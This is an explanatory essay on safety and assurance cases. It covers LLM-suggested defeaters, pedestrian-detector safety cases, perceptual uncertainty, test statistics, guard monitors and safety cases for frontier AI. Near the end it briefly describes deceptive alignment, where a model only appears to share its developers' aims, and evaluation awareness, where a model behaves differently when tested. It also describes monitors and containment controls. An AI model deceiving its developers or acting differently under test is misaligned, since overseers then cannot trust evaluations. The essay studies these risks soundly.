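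Compared with each reviewer separately, the model reached a kappa of 0.34 for "what" in the cruise control case. The other six values lay between −0.09 and 0.10, close to chance. Rohlinger and colleagues point out that this is still an improvement of about 40 per cent on the reviewers' agreement with each other, which was as low as −0.50 on the same defeaters. But they had selected those defeaters because the reviewers disagreed about them, so the reviewers' agreement was bound to be low.

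A classifier trained only on reviewers' scores can at best learn to imitate reviewers, and this one mostly learned that they often give 2s. To measure quality, it would need a training target other than the scores, such as whether the developers confirmed a defeater or changed the system because of it.

All these results describe defeaters written by GPT-4, including those in the 2026 reanalysis, which reused output from 2024. Language models have become far more capable since then, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. A better model would not solve the measurement problem, because someone would still have to decide which of its defeaters are good.

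### What a false defeater costs

Viger argues that a language model's mistakes matter less when it suggests defeaters, which are possible reasons to doubt an assurance case, than in most safety work. A model's false claim that a car brakes safely at night could lead an engineer to trust a dangerous car. A false defeater creates "false doubt rather than false confidence". An engineer would review it, so the worst outcome should be too much caution.

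This is convincing for one defeater and one attentive engineer, but less so for a list of 171. If a quarter are sound, the team has to read and dismiss about 128 others, and under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues it would also have to record a refutation of each one before the case was complete. That work takes time from testing and hazard analysis. People who have just dismissed thirty weak objections may also give the next one less attention than it deserves.

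Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, similarly argue that supervising a model's output is a different task from thinking up objections, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. They worry that automation will make the necessary thinking harder and tempt people to cut it short.

False defeaters can also create false confidence, because a case that lists a hundred refuted objections looks severely tested even if all hundred were easy to refute. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons for dismissing any defeater so that reviewers can check them. This helps, but it adds to the work the model was supposed to reduce.

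Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments. Eight of them studied whether the proposed use was effective, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that it was. Several had tested whether a model could reproduce published defeaters, which it might have seen in training. Some published defeaters, such as a power failure, were ordinary failure conditions that a hazard analysis should find anyway. Graydon and Lehman want experiments on how people perform with these tools. They also suggest comparing the tools with a checklist, which could give engineers the same common patterns of defeaters that models may absorb from their training data.

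## Applying the approach to machine-learned components

Third, Chechik and her co-authors argue that their approach is "directly applicable" to systems built with machine learning, such as self-driving cars. They illustrate this with part of a safety case for a pedestrian detector. The detector is a neural network that finds objects in camera images, classifies each one as a pedestrian or something else, and draws a box around every pedestrian.

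The car's safety goal is to keep a safe distance from all pedestrians at all times. The authors derive three requirements for the detector from this goal. It must misclassify less than a fraction ρ_mc of pedestrians, fail to detect less than a fraction ρ_md, and report nonexistent pedestrians at a rate below ρ_fp. The authors don't set values for these limits because the values depend on the system that steers and brakes. For example, a slow car has more time to recover from a missed pedestrian, so it can tolerate a higher ρ_md.

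None of these limits restricts errors in position, so a detector could satisfy all three while placing people two metres too far away. A misclassification rate measured over millions of images would also hardly change if the detector mislabelled one person for a few seconds. Such errors preceded a death in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recount that the car's sensors first detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never determined where the victim was heading.

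One branch of the safety case supports the three requirements with test results. The authors accept that tests give only limited assurance about real driving, so they add a second branch to argue that the developers followed a rigorous method.

### What the tests can establish

If a detector's true miss rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and 30,000 trials, this gives

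(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A detector with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher would have at most about a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss. A team that sees no misses in that many trials can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

The claim depends on the trials being independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but most are near-copies of the one before. The trials also have to match the conditions of use. If only 300 of them show rain at night, a perfect score supports the claim that the miss rate in those conditions is below about 1 in 100, which is a hundred times weaker than the overall figure.

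Tests alone cannot show that software meets the failure rates aviation demands. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years of testing. Aircraft makers support such claims by combining tests with evidence about how they built the software. Without that evidence, n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n hours without one. If careful development has already made engineers 95 per cent confident that the software contains no faults, the same n hours support a prediction of about 10n more hours without a failure.

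This gives the second branch of the pedestrian case a clear purpose, because evidence about development can multiply the value of tests. But the tenfold gain depends on confidence that the software has no faults at all, and nobody has that confidence in a detector whose requirements allow it to miss some people.

### Seven sources of uncertainty in perception

The second branch uses a framework that co-author Rick Salay had developed with Krzysztof Czarnecki. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) defines perceptual uncertainty as limited knowledge of the true state of the world after sensing and interpretation. For example, a pedestrian may be standing still while the car's data are equally consistent with someone about to step off the kerb. Czarnecki and Salay name seven factors that contribute to this uncertainty when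 engineers train a system on labelled examples.

| Factor | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|
| Conceptual uncertainty | People interpret the concept differently |
| Scenario coverage | The training and test scenes leave out situations that the car will meet |
| Scenario uncertainty | The scene itself hides information, as when a parked van covers half a person |
| Sensor properties | Range, resolution, noise or placement limits what the sensors record |
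| Labelling uncertainty | The people who label the images disagree or make mistakes |
| Model uncertainty | Nobody knows exactly what the network has learned or how it will decide |
| Operational domain uncertainty | Real driving, or the sensors on real cars, may differ from what the training data reflected |

The factors affect one another. If developers have not settled whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, they will not know whether to collect such scenes, and labellers will mark them inconsistently. Czarnecki and Salay suggest ways to measure some of the factors, such as counting how often labellers disagree, but leave the design of safety arguments for later work. The pedestrian case is an early attempt at such an argument and develops two of the seven factors, scenario coverage and model uncertainty.

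The case divides the scenario coverage goal by type of variation. Census data support the claim that the training images cover enough ages and ethnicities, and a standard catalogue of human postures supports the claim about poses. An expert review supports the completeness claim that these types of variation are enough.

The census and the catalogue show only what range the team should aim for, so the case also needs a count of what the images contain. The team needs to count combinations of features as well, because a data set can include plenty of children and plenty of crouching people but no crouching children. Five age groups, ten postures and four levels of light already give 200 combinations, without clothing, wheelchairs or bicycles. Czarnecki and Salay recommend labelling images with such features so that a team can calculate coverage, and say that only extensive testing and data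 collection on real roads will uncover the situations nobody thought of.

### When models agree and are wrong

Model uncertainty arises because many different networks can fit the same finite training data. These networks may all do well on images similar to the training data but differ on unfamiliar ones. The pedestrian case includes two kinds of evidence about model uncertainty.

One option is to check known properties. Anything the detector calls a pedestrian should be less than nine feet tall, and rotating an image of a pedestrian should not change the answer. Tools can sometimes check such properties over a whole range of inputs instead of a sample. But a detector that never reported a pedestrian would pass both checks. These checks can expose a bad detector, but they provide very little evidence about ρ_md, the requirement that matters most to a person in the road.

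The other kind of evidence is agreement among models. Engineers train several models that fit the data equally well, run them all on a new image, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. They can do this on test data or in the moving car, which could slow down whenever agreement falls below a threshold.

Using disagreement between models to measure uncertainty works when the models' errors differ. Suppose that none of the training images shows someone pushing a bicycle at night. Five models trained on those images may all have learned that wheels and a frame mean "not a pedestrian", and they will then confidently give the same wrong answer. The measured uncertainty would be low, so the car would not slow down.

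Models with different designs and training data do better, but nobody knows by how much. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but object to assuming that the failures are independent, because some scenes are hard for every system. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 independently, both miss the same one only once in 100 million. If the second detector also misses a tenth of the pedestrians the first misses, both miss the same one once in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Confirming independence at these rates would take the same impossible number of tests as before.

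### Human performance as a requirement

Chechik and Salay later looked for a way to specify what a vision system should do when nobody can define the objects it must recognise. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human sight as the standard. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the software's answers either.

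The team recruited about 2,000 people online, showed them each image for a fifth of a second, and asked whether it contained a car. Some images were originals, and others had one of eight changes: frost, blur, noise, compression, a brightness shift, a contrast shift, or one of two kinds of colour shift. The team scored the visible damage, Δv, from 0 (none) to 1 (most severe), using a formula that estimates how much visual information survives. For each change, it then looked for the level of damage at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount.

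Each change produces two requirements. For frost on images from ImageNet, a large public collection, they are:

- Correctness-preservation: at damage up to Δv = 0.84, the software must be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: at damage up to Δv = 0.91, the software must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the damage is minimal.

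Only the first requirement needs correctly labeled test images. The second compares the software's outputs with each other, so engineers can use it without labels.

Both requirements are relative. A program that answered "no car" to every image would meet both, because its answers would never change and its accuracy would stay equally poor as long as the mix of cars and other objects stayed the same. The requirements can therefore supplement limits such as ρ_md in the pedestrian case, but they can't replace them.

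Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. ResNet50, a widely used network, was 99.57 per cent accurate on the original images and 99.07 per cent on the frosted ones, so frosting more than doubled its error rate. The accuracy of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, fell from 99.5 to 94.1 per cent.

A classifier can fail this check without having a real weakness. With added noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, but the standard error of that estimate was 0.61 points, so the true drop could well be zero. The check requires 95 per cent confidence that accuracy does not drop at all, so a classifier that was exactly as accurate on altered images as on the originals would pass only about one time in twenty.

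Hu and colleagues also report that their requirements reveal weaknesses that existing benchmarks miss. In one example, a classifier came second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for giving the same answers before and after compression. The published figures for this classifier are inconsistent. It was wrong on 0.6 per cent of the originals and 3.4 per cent of the compressed images, so in a car-or-not task it can have changed its answer on at most about 4 per cent of them, but the paper reports more than 6 per cent. In another example, the gap between the top and bottom classifiers is about a tenth of a percentage point, which is smaller than the sampling error reported for ResNet50. The comparison of damage ranges is more convincing, because it shows that the benchmark images for frost, blur and noise do not include the most severe damage that people can tolerate.

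Human tolerance is a useful standard because it replaces an arbitrary limit with a measured one, but it has some odd consequences. A smaller experiment would detect a real decline in human performance only at a higher level of distortion, so it would set a higher threshold and make the requirement stricter. Showing participants each image for a fifth of a second allows a fair comparison between human vision and software, but a driver can look for longer and may cope with more frost than the participants did. The standard also sets no requirement beyond the threshold, although a car in thick fog still has to do something safe.

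Matching human performance may not be good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought it would be a disaster if driverless cars killed even a tenth as many people as German traffic does now. Cars can also carry radar, which works when a human eye doesn't, so a requirement based on human sight may be too weak for the whole vehicle and is best used as a minimum for the camera software.

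### How directly the approach applies

The structure of an assurance case carries over to machine learning. The pedestrian case has goals, strategies and evidence like any other, and it makes weak points such as the expert review easy to find. The difficulty is the evidence, as Chechik and her co-authors concede in their closing remarks, where they describe verification of neural networks as immature and note that nobody can review a trained network by reading it.

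Burton and Herd go further by asking when any convincing argument is possible. They cite a 2020 paper by Hu, Chechik and others on human performance, but not the 2019 paper. They distinguish doubt about a measurement, doubt about whether the evidence is complete, and doubt about whether anyone understands how the situation works. The 30,000 trials reduce the first kind. The second includes doubt about whether the trials represent real roads. The third includes doubt about whether the team knows which features of a road matter, and numbers do little to reduce it.

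Burton and Herd's conclusion depends on where the uncertainty lies. A convincing case may eventually be possible if the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or if the system is an opaque network but its task is simple and well defined. If environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing case inconceivable with the methods of 2023. Pedestrian detection on city streets looks like this situation. They cite earlier work in which Burton and colleagues built a convincing case for a simple learned function in a car's chassis control. They advise starting with a restricted task and environment, and relaxing the restrictions as evidence from operation comes in.

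Bloomfield and Rushby prefer not to depend on the learned component. They propose guarding it with a simpler system that monitors its behaviour and steps in when something is unsafe. For example, a drone controlled by machine learning might be safe anywhere inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Engineers can verify both systems by established methods, so the safety argument needs very few assumptions about the learned controller.

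A guard for the pedestrian detector is much harder to build, because it must also locate pedestrians. If it uses machine learning to do so, it has the same problem as the detector. An automatic emergency brake without machine learning is easier to verify, but it deals mainly with forward collisions, while one American study sorted accidents into 37 categories. It may also brake too often. Another option is to change the vehicle's task, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own fenced track so that it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

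Bloomfield and Rushby still want an assurance case, with one part for the guard and an argument that connects it to the rest of the system. They disagree with the pedestrian case about how much to rely on evidence of careful training. They also lack a complete solution for a detector with no independent guard, and they accept that such systems need both approaches.

Better understanding of neural networks would reduce the need for guards. In 2019 Chechik and her co-authors called the inability to read a trained network a serious obstacle and noted that researchers were working on it. That research has since produced useful tools, but not the full understanding a reviewer would want. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, to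 safety work that could be useful within 18 months. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a similar shift in another team, towards problems that researchers can test on today's models.

One method that Lindsey considers promising translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its working models, though the team says they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In an assurance case, these tools would support a claim about monitoring, but not yet the claim that reviewers know what the network has learned.

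### General-purpose models

The pedestrian detector has a definite job, but a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots and software agents, may be used for tasks as different as writing code and giving medical advice. If engineers do not know what the uses will be, they cannot draw the representative sample that the calculation with 30,000 trials requires. Nanda's talk also discusses evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a perfect sample of tasks will not match the conditions of use.

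AI companies and government researchers have nevertheless begun to write safety cases for these models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that this work uses the name from safety engineering but leaves out much of the method. Most of the cases they examined try to show that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests have found no serious problem. They point out that aerospace engineers justify an engine by the decisions they made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument. The pedestrian case has the same division between tests and development. Feakins and colleagues do not cite it, and both draw on a much older tradition, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

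Feakins and colleagues also find that developers have not settled what counts as a hazard. Some define catastrophic harm as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The researchers ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides.

The top goal in their own example, drawn in GSN, is that a frontier AI system (one among the most capable) does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example includes two hazardous events: the model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The argument over controls covers development, deployment and the period afterwards.

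The top goal does not follow by the standard of the lane management example. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the two events are only two of many, so the argument would need a completeness claim that no other event could cause a catastrophe. That claim is difficult to support for a car's lane-keeping system, and it is hard to see what evidence could support it for a model that can attempt almost any task involving a computer.

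OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases before deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily match the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

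By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes controls outside the model. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These controls are closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's guards than to evidence of careful training.

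They also make part of the argument more manageable. "The model cannot reach the internet during training" is a claim about a network and its barriers, which engineers can inspect and attack without knowing everything the model might do. Once the company releases the model to the public, that barrier is gone, and the safety case has to rely much more on the model's behavior.
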